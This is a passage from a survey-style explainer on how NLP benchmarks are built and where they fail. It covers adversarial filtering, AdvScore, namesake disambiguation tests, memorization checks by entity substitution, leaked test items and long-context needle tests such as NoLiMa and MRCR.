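1. They trained RoBERTa on 6,000 of the 53,000 validated sentences and discarded those 6,000. RoBERTa then converted each of the other 47,000 into a vector.
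2. They trained 64 linear classifiers, which predict the answer from a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. Each trained on a different random set of 10,000 sentences and predicted the answers to the rest.
3. Each sentence received a score, the share of correct predictions among the classifiers that had not trained on it.
4. They deleted the 500 highest-scoring sentences, provided that each scored at least 0.75.
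5. They repeated steps 2 to 4 with new classifiers until a round deleted fewer than 500 sentences or fewer than 10,000 remained.

Here is a small example with invented numbers. There are three pairs of sentences (A, B and C) and six classifiers, each trained on two sentences. Each round deletes at most two sentences, and the threshold is again 0.75.

| Sentence | Correct predictions, round 1 | After round 1 | Correct predictions, round 2 | Result |
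|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4 of 4 | Deleted | | Deleted |
| A2 | 2 of 4 | Stays | 2 of 3 | Kept |
| B1 | 4 of 4 | Deleted | | Deleted |
| B2 | 3 of 4 | Stays | 1 of 3 | Kept |
| C1 | 2 of 4 | Stays | 1 of 3 | Kept |
| C2 | 1 of 4 | Stays | 2 of 3 | Kept |

B2 reaches the threshold in the first round, but A1 and B1 score higher and are deleted instead. The classifiers can no longer learn from those two in the second round, so B2 becomes harder to predict. Deleting in small steps therefore keeps sentences that are predictable only because of others. The filter also breaks up pairs, as A2 and B2 have lost their partners. Sakaguchi and colleagues put the share of unpaired sentences in the filtered set at about a third, and Kocijan and colleagues at slightly more than half. The count by Elazar and colleagues implies that 55% of the development set is unpaired, which supports the higher figure.

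One deleted sentence says that a monkey loved playing with balls but ignored some blocks "because he found them exciting", and the system has to say what "them" refers to. The positive word "exciting" describes the thing the monkey loved, and many other sentences follow the same pattern. One sentence that remained says that Robert woke up at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, so "he" had less time to get ready for school.

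AFLite left 12,282 sentences. Sakaguchi and colleagues measured its effect by comparing the vectors of sentences whose answer is the first option with those whose answer is the second. The difference fell from 2.53 to 0.12, where 0 means that the two groups look alike. Random deletion lowered it only to 2.51. But AFLite used these same vectors to choose which sentences to delete, so the drop doesn't show that other models will find no cues. Elazar and colleagues also say it is unclear how free the filtered set is of unwanted cues.

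A deeper problem is that RoBERTa's vectors may also contain the result of real reference resolution. A person would solve the monkey sentence by knowing that people love exciting things, which is the kind of common sense that WinoGrande was meant to test. If RoBERTa solves it the same way and the classifiers can read the right answer from its vector, AFLite still deletes the sentence.

### Choosing the most similar wrong options

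*PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can tell which character is speaking in short exchanges from novels, screenplays and educational videos. Each question identifies the first speaker, and the model has to identify the second. For the novels and screenplays, it chooses from four characters, each with a written profile.

A program picks the three wrong characters by comparing profiles. An embedding model turns each profile into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the profiles are, with 1 meaning that the vectors point the same way. The program uses three embedding models from different developers and, for each model, picks the wrong character most similar to the right one. This makes the options less dependent on any one model's measure of similarity.

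Zhou and colleagues then removed replies of fewer than 25 tokens (words or pieces of words), and any item on which the language model Qwen-max gave the correct character a probability above 50%. This cut the set from about 110,000 items to 28,565. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly 68.8% of the time. Qwen-max scored 36.1%, but that score is a poor measure of its ability, because the filter had removed the items it was most likely to answer correctly.

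When options are chosen for their similarity to the right answer, one of them may be the right answer under another name. An item from *A Storm of Swords* includes both "Tywin Lannister" and "Lord Tywin Lannister" as options. The answer key lists Tywin, but according to the study's own analysis, only his son Tyrion could be speaking. Another item offers "Huck Finn" and "Huckleberry Finn" as separate characters, though neither can be the answer because Huck is the first speaker.

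The filter can make errors in the answer key more common. If the listed answer is wrong, a good model gives it a low probability, so the item stays in the test.

Builders can also take wrong options from mistakes that models make. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a multiple-choice version of the school mathematics test GSM8K whose wrong options come from errors by 60 open models. Because the options are numbers, two different ones can't both be the answer to the same question. When the options are characters or places, builders need to check that no two of them name the same one.

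### The case against selecting by failure

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that questions on which current models fail are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. One of their concerns is that selecting such questions rewards new models for being different from current ones rather than better. Suppose an old model misses 200 of 1,000 questions, and those 200 become the benchmark. A new model also misses 200 of the 1,000, but only 40 of those are in the benchmark. The old model scores 0% on the benchmark and the new one 80%, although they are equally accurate on the full set.

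They also warn that filtering removes questions that test skills the model already has. If the model resolves most pronouns correctly, the questions it misses will contain fewer ordinary pronouns and more of whatever else confuses it, such as arithmetic or German titles. The choice of model therefore matters, because a question missed by a solver that can't resolve references at all is one that the solver's shortcuts can't answer, while a question missed by a model that can resolve some references could be hard for any reason.

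Phang, Chen and colleagues tested these concerns by running a version of AFLite with 18 different models on four benchmarks (*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, 2021). Stronger filtering models produced harder tests. On MNLI, whose inference items have three possible answers, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with one of the strongest models.

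The choice of filter also changed the models' ranking. Most models fell several places when the filter used the same pretrained model as they did, and none rose. Phang and colleagues therefore recommend not measuring a test's difficulty with the model that filtered it. They point out that some instability is unavoidable, since small differences decide the ranking when every model scores close to chance.

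Human annotators had also agreed less on the surviving items. Such items may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the mislabelled share grows as the model used for filtering improves. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have a wrong answer key, and the model misses all 50. If it answers 90% of the other 950 correctly, it misses 95 of them, so 50 of the 145 selected questions, or 34%, are mislabelled. If it answers 98% correctly, it misses only 19 of them, and the mislabelled share rises to 72%.

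The clearest measurement comes from *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026), which used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that people have relabelled twice. By one of those relabellings, 11.1% of all the labels were wrong. The share rose to 28% among images that one standard classifier missed and 61% among images that all 66 classifiers missed. Text benchmarks have different error rates, but the same mechanism applies to them.

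### Checking the questions on people

Defenders of these procedures reply that people can check the selected questions. Guo provides some support for this. ImageNet-A also kept images that a model got wrong, but people then selected the clear ones. About 10% of its labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself.

People also did well on *PersonaEval*. Twenty volunteers answered 50 items that the model DeepSeek-R1 had answered confidently but incorrectly, and they agreed with the answer key 90.8% of the time. Wrong keys should be unusually common among such items, so the high agreement is good evidence that errors like the one about Tywin are exceptions.

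Kovatchev and colleagues answer the complaint that questions written to fool a model are unnatural. They argue that people can understand surprising and complicated sentences, so a good system should too.

Human checks can remove ambiguous and mislabelled items, but the questions that remain still depend on one model's faults. The checks also don't show which ability a question tests. For example, a person can easily answer a question that a model misses because it makes an arithmetic error.

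### AdvScore

As models improve, a test that was hard for them may stop being so. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, proposed AdvScore to measure whether a question is still harder for models than for people. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together:

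chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*γ*(*β* − *θ*)))

Here *β* is the test-taker's skill, *θ* is the question's difficulty, and *γ* is how sharply the question separates skilled from unskilled test-takers. If skill equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The score for a question is then:

AdvScore = *μ* / (1 + *δ*) × (1 + *κ*)

- *μ* is the lead of people over models. It is the chance that a typical above-average person answers correctly, minus the same chance for a typical above-average model.
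- *δ* measures how much the estimated chances differ among the most skilled people, which may be a sign of ambiguity.
- *κ* is a bonus for questions that separate test-takers well. It is defined by an integral that works out to 1 − e^(−*γ*) when *γ* is positive.

Suppose the typical person has a skill of 1, the typical model has a skill of 0, and a question has a difficulty of 0.5 and a *γ* of 2. The person has a 73% chance of answering correctly and the model has a 27% chance, so *μ* is 0.46 and *κ* is 0.86. If *δ* is 0.1, the question scores 0.78. A positive score means the question favours people.

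The penalty for disagreement lowers the score by a third at most, because *δ* is an average deviation between probabilities and can't exceed 0.5. The better protection against ambiguity is *γ*, which is zero when skill makes no difference to whether anyone answers correctly. Everyone's estimated chance of answering correctly is then 50%, and the score is zero.

Sung and colleagues applied the measure to four datasets, using answers from people and from ten models released between 2020 and 2024. TrickMe is the set of Quizbowl questions from Wallace and colleagues, FM2 contains claims to fact-check, and Bamboogle consists of two-step general-knowledge questions. Sung's team built the fourth, AdvQA. Writers produced 399 questions using a tool that showed live model answers, and experts cut the set to 182.

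| Dataset | Lead of people (*μ*) | Disagreement (*δ*) | Separation (*κ*) | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

TrickMe scored highest with the models of 2020 but dropped sharply over the next four years. FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022, meaning that models found them easier than people did. The newest models in the comparison date from 2024, and later ones may have reduced AdvQA's lead too.

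The score also depends on which people take the test. On a Bamboogle question about who directed the highest-grossing film, one person answered "No idea" and GPT-4 named James Cameron. The difference reflects knowledge of films rather than reading skill.

A positive AdvScore doesn't show which ability a model lacks, either. One AdvQA question asks for the president of the country that the second letter of "BRICS" stands for. GPT-4 answered "Russia", so it apparently identified the right country but named it instead of its president. A positive score is good evidence that questions aren't merely ambiguous or out of date. To show that they test reference resolution, a builder still needs evidence about what makes them hard, such as a minimal pair in which only the reference changes.

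### What a failure means with the models of 2026

Newer models have made it riskier to treat a model's failure as a sign that a question is good. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts checked six physics benchmarks and found incorrect reference solutions, ambiguous questions or grading mistakes in every one. The models often had a correct solution where the reference was wrong, so the published scores understated their ability.

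Some builders therefore check the questions that models miss before keeping them. *DatBench* (2026), a collection of tests about images, sends every item that all its models miss to another model, which acts as a judge. In the chart-reading test ChartQAPro, every model missed the same 693 of 1,948 items. The judge removed nearly half of these (335) as ambiguous, mislabelled or too low in resolution, though it can also make mistakes.

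*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) reverses the usual filter by rejecting questions that models often get wrong. Each of its multiple-choice questions contains one option that a badly behaved model would choose. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each answer every question ten times. If any of them picks the bad option more than 20% of the time, the question is rejected, because the paper treats this as strong evidence of ambiguity. Quoref's procedure would have kept a question because a model got it wrong. The reversed filter yields clearer questions, but it also removes any sound question that exposes a real fault in one of the three models.

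Benchmark builders who filter questions with current models can check whether the filter has affected the comparison between systems. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, does this by comparing 15 models from the five families used in the filtering with three models from other families, question by question.

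## Entities that share a name, and answers from memory

Wikipedia has articles on two men called Abe Lincoln, a president of the United States and a trombonist. If a program is asked "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?" and searches for the name, it finds both articles. The name is the most distinctive keyword in the question, but it matches both men equally well, so the program can only choose between them by using the rest of the question.

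Shared names also create a new shortcut, which is to pick the most famous person or thing with that name. Ordinary benchmarks seldom expose it because most of their questions are about famous people and things.

### The president and the trombonist

*Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (Chen, Gudipati and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test called AmbER sets to expose it. Each set contains questions about several entities with the same name, including the most popular one. A system that always picks the president will correctly answer a question about his battles. As with Winograd pairs, it therefore gets credit for telling the two men apart only if it also correctly answers the question about the trombonist.

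A program built the sets in four steps:

1. It collected names shared by several entries in Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia.
2. It ranked the entries by how often people viewed their Wikipedia articles in October 2019, and dropped names for which the most popular entry had a lead of less than 10%.
3. It looked up certain kinds of facts, such as a person's instrument, sport or military branch. It kept a fact only if no other entity in the set had a fact of that kind. "Where was Abe Lincoln born?" would not qualify, since it applies to both men.
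4. It inserted the name into question templates that the researchers had written.

This produced 2,093 sets about people and 5,237 about things such as films, songs and companies, with 19,746 questions in total. Chen and colleagues used the questions to test four retrievers, programs that search Wikipedia for the article that contains the answer to a question. TF-IDF matches words, and DPR compares vectors that represent the question and the text. BLINK and Bootleg try to identify the entities that the question mentions. The table shows results for the questions about people.

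| Retriever | Right article first, most popular person | Right article first, others | All questions in the set correct | Namesake ranked above the right article, most popular person | Namesake ranked above the right article, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 28.2% | 7.3% | 0.1% | 27.9% | 76.1% |
| DPR | 19.6% | 7.9% | 1.1% | 2.6% | 27.0% |
| BLINK | 40.5% | 24.6% | 6.6% | 4.4% | 27.6% |
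| Bootleg | 77.1% | 59.1% | 36.1% | 3.7% | 28.7% |

All four retrievers did worse on the less popular people. The last two columns are the most direct evidence of a bias towards famous people, because a retriever can miss an article for reasons unrelated to names. For example, DPR failed on 92.1% of the questions about less popular people, but it ranked a namesake above the right article on only 27.0%. Confusion with a namesake accounts for about 70% of Bootleg's failures on these questions.

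As with Winograd pairs, the whole-set score is low mostly because every question in a set must be answered correctly. The sets contain 2.8 questions on average, so if errors were random, Bootleg's overall accuracy of 67.2% would leave only about a third of the sets completely right.

The bias probably has several causes. TF-IDF uses no information about fame, so Chen and colleagues suggest that it favours popular entities because their articles are longer and repeat the search words more often. Language models may pick up the bias from their training text. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often entities appear in the public training data of OLMo, an open model. Language models' popularity judgements followed that frequency more closely than they followed popularity on Wikipedia.

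The questions are easy for humans. Seven people answered about 120 of them, each time choosing among three articles whose subjects share a name. They chose correctly on 100% of the questions about people and 97.9% of those about things, while Bootleg chose correctly on 79.6% and 73.1%.

AmbER sets still allow type matching. Only one Abe Lincoln in the set plays an instrument, so a system could gather every article with that name and pick the one that mentions an instrument. "Where was Abe Lincoln the trombonist born?" would be harder, because both men have a birthplace and only the word "trombonist" distinguishes them.

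Chen and colleagues also tested systems that read the retrieved articles and extract an answer. On the sets about things, one such system, when given the right article, scored 85.1 F1 for the most popular entities and 81.8 for the others. When given the top 20 results from DPR instead, it scored 31.3 and 20.4. They conclude that the bias comes from the retrievers rather than the reading systems. But a system given only the right article never has to choose between entities that share a name, so this experiment doesn't test whether it can tell them apart.

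### Reading about several namesakes at once

Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) tested this in *AmbigDocs* by giving language models a set of documents about different entities that share a name. They took the names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles a name could refer to. For each name, they selected two passages on similar topics and had a language model write a question that both could answer. The dataset has 36,098 questions, with an average of nearly three answers each.

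One question asks when Senator Grundy served in the United States Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838 and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930. The study sorts responses into five categories:

- **Complete:** both senators, each with his own dates.
- **Partial:** one senator, identified by his full name, with his dates.
- **Ambiguous:** one senator's dates, attributed only to "Senator Grundy".
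- **Merged:** both sets of dates, attributed to a single "Senator Grundy".
- **No answer.**

The most misleading answers merge entities that share a name. Llama 2 7B, for example, described a single senator who served from 1929 to 1930 and again from 1829 to 1838. A scoring program that checked only for the right dates would give this answer full marks.

GPT-4 gave complete answers to about 38% of the questions, and to 58% when its prompt included two worked examples. At least some of its incomplete answers therefore occurred because the prompt without examples didn't make it clear enough that an answer should cover everyone.

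*Who's Who* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2024) presents WhoQA, a dataset of 5,152 questions of this kind. One asks for George Washington's occupation, and the documents describe a president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist with that name. An answer counts as correct only if it covers all of them. The last column shows accuracy when the prompt included worked examples and warned that the documents conflicted.

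| Model | One document at a time | All documents | All documents, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 97.8% | 83.8% | 86.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.5% | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 97.9% | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 95.9% | 28.2% | 66.8% |

The models could find each answer separately. For each model, Pham and colleagues then read up to 100 responses that contained none of the right answers. In 99% of those from GPT-3.5, the model declined to answer, often asking which of several people with the same name the user meant. The test counts that as a failure. Qwen often gave one person's answer as if no one else had the name, which is more likely to mislead a user.

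### When to choose and when to ask

GPT-3.5's request for clarification is a reasonable response to the question about George Washington's occupation, but it would be a poor one to the question about Abe Lincoln's instrument, which has only one sensible reading. Test builders therefore have to decide whether each question makes clear who or what it refers to before they can score the answers.

If the question does not make clear which entity the user means, the best response depends partly on how many possibilities there are. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) trains a model to list the options with a short answer for each if there are two or three, to list them without answers if there are four to eight, and to ask an open question if there are more. Lee, Ye and Choi add that when people nearly always use a name to mean one particular entity, answering for that one can be more useful than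 declining.

That exception makes testing harder, because a system may give the president's occupation whether or not it considered the other George Washingtons. A minimal pair of questions could separate the two cases: "Where was George Washington born?" and "Where was George Washington the trombonist born?" A system that always picks the president would give the same birthplace for both.

The right candidate can also be missing. In *Select, Don't Train*, Polat, Daza and colleagues (2026) used a search program to find 16 candidates for each name in a text. A language model then chose one or replied that none fitted. With a simple word-matching search, this method scored 86.3 F1 on *ZELDA*, a collection of tests of linking names to Wikipedia articles, compared with 82.3 for the previous best system. It scored 90.7 when correctly rejecting all the candidates also earned credit. ZELDA includes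 questions in which a famous namesake competes with the right answer, but it also includes ordinary news and social media posts, so these averages don't show how often fame misled the model.

Prominence can still mislead much newer models. *LiveGeo* (2026), a test of agents that identify places, reports that Claude Opus 5 found both St Pancras International station and the hotel St. Pancras London. It opened the details of the hotel, which was the correct answer, but then chose the station because it was more prominent. This is only one case, but it shows that a model can find the right candidate and still answer incorrectly.

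### Search agents that could ask

*DEEPAMBIGQA* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines shared names with multi-step questions. One question is which films were directed by cast members of *City of God*, a title shared by a 2002 film and a 2011 film. The correct answer includes two films directed by members of the 2002 cast and four by members of the 2011 cast. A system that considers only the 2002 film therefore has perfect precision but a recall of 0.33.

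GPT-5 with a search tool showed a milder form of this pattern. Its recall was 0.48 on questions with shared names and 0.71 on the others, while its precision was similar (0.91 and 0.93). Telling it to clarify the possible meanings before searching raised its recall on questions with shared names by 0.13. It found the complete set of answers for only 13% of the questions with shared names and 21% of the others, so much of the difficulty does not come from shared names.

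In *InteractComp*, by Deng, Huang and colleagues (2025), agents can also ask a simulated user yes-or-no questions. Each of its 210 questions describes an obscure target using only facts that also fit a more popular alternative. The two share a description rather than a name, but the tempting wrong answer is again the more famous one.

| What GPT-5 could use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Memory only | 7.6% |
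| Search | 9.5% |
| Questions to the user | 25.2% |
| Search and questions to the user | 13.7% |
| The distinguishing facts, supplied in advance | 67.9% |

GPT-5 did worse when it could both search and ask questions than when it could only ask. It may have searched instead of asking, even though searching could not settle the answer. In a separate experiment, requiring it to ask eight questions before answering raised its accuracy from 20% to 40%. Scores without asking are low partly because the test's builders revised questions that at least two of three models, including GPT-5, could answer without asking.

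Models from the first half of 2026 did better on a similar test, but still struggled. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench, a set of 211 multi-step questions, mostly in Chinese, with one to three ambiguous steps each. About 38% of the ambiguities concern which entity a description refers to. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 40.8% of the questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 39.8%. On unambiguous questions, Gemini scored 81.0%. A reminder to watch for ambiguity raised Gemini's score on the ambiguous questions to 53.1%, but Claude's fell to 38.9%.

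On average, models got past an ambiguous step 93.4% of the time if they searched and then asked the user. They succeeded 56.5% of the time if they guessed immediately, and 51.9% if they searched repeatedly and then guessed. The models chose when to search and may have searched more on harder steps, so these figures don't prove that the extra searching did harm. InteractComp's experiment, which required models to ask questions, is better evidence that asking helps.

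### When the answer comes from memory

Without its search tool, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 19.9% of DiscoBench questions correctly, nearly half its score with search. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, which scored highest with search, dropped to 2.4% without it. *When Search Agents Should Ask* correctly concludes that memory alone can't solve the test, but memory may account for a large part of Gemini's score.

On any test about real people and events, a system might answer correctly from memory rather than from the passage. Adding distractors doesn't rule this out, because a system that already knows the answer can ignore the passage.

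Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, tested whether systems answer from memory by changing the answer in the passage. Their method, entity substitution, replaces every mention of the correct answer with another entity. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan instead of Germany in April 1917. If a system is then asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the answer "Taiwan" shows that it used the passage, and "Germany" suggests that it used its memory.

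The researchers considered only questions that a system had answered correctly with the original passage, and measured:

memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

Suppose a system gives the original answer to 15 of 100 altered questions, the substitute to 45 and something else to 40. Its ratio is 15/(15 + 45), or 25%. The ratio leaves out the 40 other answers, so a low ratio does not prove that a system reliably follows the passage.

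The main tests used Google's language model T5, trained on *Natural Questions*, a collection of real search queries. The table shows its memorization ratio before and after the researchers added altered passages to its training data. The last two columns show exact match on unaltered passages.

| Test questions | Ratio before | Ratio after | Exact match before | Exact match after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
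| Seen in training | 29.5% | 2.6% | 70.9% | 64.9% |
| New, but with an answer seen in training | 27.1% | 1.9% | 62.7% | 64.2% |
| New, with an answer not seen in training | 1.5% | 0.0% | 32.9% | 40.0% |
| From NewsQA | 9.3% | 0.6% | 21.4% | 25.8% |

The model relied on memory mostly when it had seen the answer in training. Training on altered passages nearly eliminated this reliance and improved accuracy on new questions. Larger models relied on memory more. On questions with familiar answers, the ratio rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

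That trend is not a reliable guide to today's much larger models, which developers train differently. In *MisleadQA*, newer models often did the opposite, giving a false answer from the text when they could have answered correctly from memory.

Following the text is not always sensible either. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a date or number in the text with a name, T5 still returned the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. A person would also distrust a passage that said a war began in "the United Nations".

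Entity substitution does not rule out word matching, because the new answer appears in the same place as the old one. Suppose a benchmark builder changes the dates for St. Kazimierz Church from 1688–1692 to 1702–1706, both in the original Warsaw passage and in the version rewritten to defeat word matching. Word matching should still find the answer in the original passage but fail on the rewritten one.

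| Passage | Memory | Type and word matching |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Correct | Correct |
| Original, new dates | Wrong | Correct |
| Rewritten | Correct | Wrong |
| Rewritten, new dates | Wrong | Wrong |

Only the last version makes both shortcuts fail.

### Invented names and their cost

Substitution makes some passages harder to read. When Longpre and colleagues replaced answers with others of the same type, human judges found the wording grammatical in 84% of the altered passages, compared with 98% of the originals. The judges could identify the intended answer in 82% of the altered passages, compared with 91% of the originals. Even a careful reader can therefore be expected to make a few errors on altered passages.

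Pham and colleagues also object that models trained to be factual may avoid statements that contradict facts they have learned. A model that avoids giving the answer "Taiwan" may still have interpreted the passage correctly. WhoQA does not have this problem because it uses real Wikipedia text, but a model may then be able to answer from memory what the president did for a living.

Invented names are a compromise between passages that match what a model has learned and passages that contradict it. A model has learned nothing about Evan Hale, the invented man in REALHOP's repaired questions, so a passage about him does neither. Changing the names alone may not be enough, though, because a model could recognise a famous person from the remaining facts.

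Invented names make a test less realistic. Real names carry information about a person's sex, language or period, which readers use to work out references, and an invented name may carry less or suggest something false. Invented people also aren't famous, so a test that contains only them can't detect a bias towards famous people. A builder could test for this bias by giving an invented person a famous name, such as a George Washington who repairs clocks in Leeds. The passage wouldn't contradict any known fact about the president, but a system that always took the name to mean the president would be wrong.

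### Leaked test items

A model may also have memorized the test itself. A test item has leaked if it was in the model's training data, and the leak is most serious when the answer was there too. The Winograd schemas are an obvious risk because they have been public for so long.

A partial leak can inflate a score without explaining all of it. Suppose 30% of the Winograd sentences had leaked and a model remembered their answers. If it guessed on the rest, it would score 65%. To score 90%, it would need to get about 86% of the other sentences right.

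The most direct check is to search the training data for the test items. This works for open models such as OLMo, but most leading developers do not publish their training data. A search for exact wording can also miss paraphrases and translations.

In a broader check, Longpre and colleagues separated new questions by whether the answer had appeared as an answer in training. T5 scored about 30 points higher on those with familiar answers. The gap may not be due to memory alone, because questions with unusual answers may be harder for other reasons. The memorization ratios are better evidence, since they show what the model did when the passage contradicted its memory.

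Benchmark builders who can't see the training data can instead test the model without the evidence, as InteractComp and DiscoBench do. A high score is then a warning sign, but it doesn't show whether the item leaked or the model learned the fact elsewhere. A low score is only partly reassuring, because a model may recall an item only when it sees the full wording.

Changing the items avoids that problem. A model that has memorised a Winograd sentence and its answer may repeat the answer after a builder changes the decisive word, and so fail the pair. This works only if the model hasn't seen the partner sentence, but Winograd schemas are published in pairs, so the model may have seen both. A builder who suspects a leak therefore needs new pairs, written after the model's training ended.

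## Finding one item among many similar ones in long documents

Builders can avoid leaked items by planting a new sentence in existing text. The developer Greg Kamradt did this in 2023 to test how much of a long text a language model can use. He took essays by the investor Paul Graham and inserted a sentence saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. He then asked the model what the best thing to do in San Francisco was. He could test any position and any length by moving the sentence and adding more essays. Many later tests of long texts follow the pattern of this needle-in-a-haystack test.

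The needle-in-a-haystack task is a weak test of reference resolution. The needle, a sentence recommending something to do in San Francisco, contains nearly all the words of the question, and nothing else in the essays makes such a recommendation. Word matching always finds the needle, however many essays surround it, so a correct answer is not evidence that a system resolves references.

Tests of this kind are also too easy for current models. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) built a harder version that requires the model to combine two planted facts scattered among unrelated ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash still answered at least 98% of the questions correctly at every length up to a million characters.

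*RULER* (Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) makes the test harder in several ways. In one version, the text contains many needles of the same form, each linking a different keyword to a different number, and the model must give the number for one keyword. The other numbers are distractors of the same type, but word matching still finds the right needle because the keyword appears in the question. Other RULER tasks require the model to count words or to answer SQuAD and HotpotQA questions with many extra paragraphs added. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 90.4% on the SQuAD task with 4,000 tokens of text and 88.2% with 128,000.

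A benchmark builder can stop word matching from working either by removing the words that the needle shares with the question or by giving every candidate the same words.

### Removing the shared words

*NoLiMa*, by Modarressi and colleagues (2025), removes the distinctive words shared by the question and the needle. One needle is a statement that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To connect them, a reader has to know that the opera house is in Dresden and infer that someone who lives next to it has been to the city.

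The test therefore requires world knowledge as well as reference resolution. A model that has never learned where the Semper Opera House is will fail even if it finds the sentence. Asking the same question about a very short text checks for this, because the sentence is then easy to find. Pal, Hovsepian and colleagues (2025), in *Tagging-Augmented Generation*, tested two Claude models at several text lengths.

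| Length of text (tokens) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 81.2% | 94.7% |
| 500 | 86.2% | 93.5% |
| 16,000 | 46.0% | 55.8% |
| 32,000 | 32.7% | 45.6% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the knowledge it needed for at least 94% of the questions, so missing knowledge explains little of its drop to 45.6%. Pal and colleagues also reduced errors on short texts by adding to the prompt definitions of the kinds of things the needles mention, which raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 250 tokens from 81.2% to 91.3%.

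The best models have improved much since then. Banerjee and colleagues placed NoLiMa needles in texts of 10,000 to a million characters and asked models to cite by number the lines that supported their answers. In one needle, Stuart mentions being vegan for years, and the models had to identify who cannot eat brandade, a dish made with fish. In part of the experiment, the researchers also planted a second sentence that supplied the missing world knowledge. The table shows how often each model cited each sentence.

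| Model | Sentence about the character | Sentence with the background fact |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 98.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.5% | 85.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% | 21.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% | 29.4% |

Banerjee and colleagues treat a missing citation as a failure to find or credit the evidence. This is reasonable for the sentence about the character but less convincing for the background fact, because a model that learned what brandade contains during training can answer without looking it up. Sonnet's 21.4% may partly reflect this. The sample is also small, with four needles at four depths for each length.

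Asking for line numbers also raised the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 points on texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, so some of their earlier errors must have come from how they approached the task rather than from an inability to find the sentence.

Even without shared words, a model can find the needle by word association, because "Semper Opera House" and "Dresden" often occur together in ordinary text. The rules for Winograd schemas exclude this shortcut. Yuki is the only person in that sentence, so the model can then return the name without working out what the sentence means. To prevent this, a benchmark builder could add a sentence in which Stuart still hopes to see the Semper Opera House for the first time. Both sentences would then be equally associated with Dresden, and the model would need to use their meaning to tell who has been there.

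### Repeating the same request

In multi-round coreference resolution (MRCR), the model receives a long conversation in which a user makes the same request several times, and must then reproduce one particular reply. Google introduced the task in its 2024 report on Gemini 1.5 and used it again that year in a set of tests called *Michelangelo*. OpenAI released its own version in 2025.

Here is a small example with six requests:

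1. Write a poem about tapirs.
2. Write an essay about tapirs.
3. Write a poem about tapirs.
4. Write a poem about frogs.
5. Write a poem about tapirs.
6. Write a poem about tapirs.

The model then has to reproduce the third poem about tapirs, which is reply 5. The question's words match replies 1, 3, 5 and 6 equally well, so word matching cannot choose between them. Several faulty rules lead to different replies:

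| What the system does | Reply it returns |
|---|---|
| Follows the whole description | 5 |
| Ignores "poem" | 3 |
| Ignores "about tapirs" | 4 |
| Takes the first match | 1 |
| Takes the last match | 6 |

MRCR requires a model to count and to copy a long reply accurately, as well as to resolve a reference. A model may correctly interpret which poem the user means but miscount. If it stops one poem too early, it returns reply 3, the same reply it would return if it had ignored the word "poem". One wrong answer therefore can't reveal the cause, but the pattern of errors over many conversations can.

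A correct answer is better evidence that a model resolved the reference when the document repeats the request more times, just as it is when a passage contains extra dates. Suppose the model either resolves the reference or only matches words and picks among the matches at random. With eight identical requests, one correct answer raises the probability that it resolved the reference from 0.5 to 0.89.

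OpenAI's version compares the model's text with the right reply character by character:

score = 2 × matching characters / total characters in both texts

If both texts have 400 characters and 100 of them match, the score is 0.25. Two poems about tapirs will share some stretches of letters, so a model gets a little credit for copying the wrong one. An average score of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean the model chose correctly 70% of the time.

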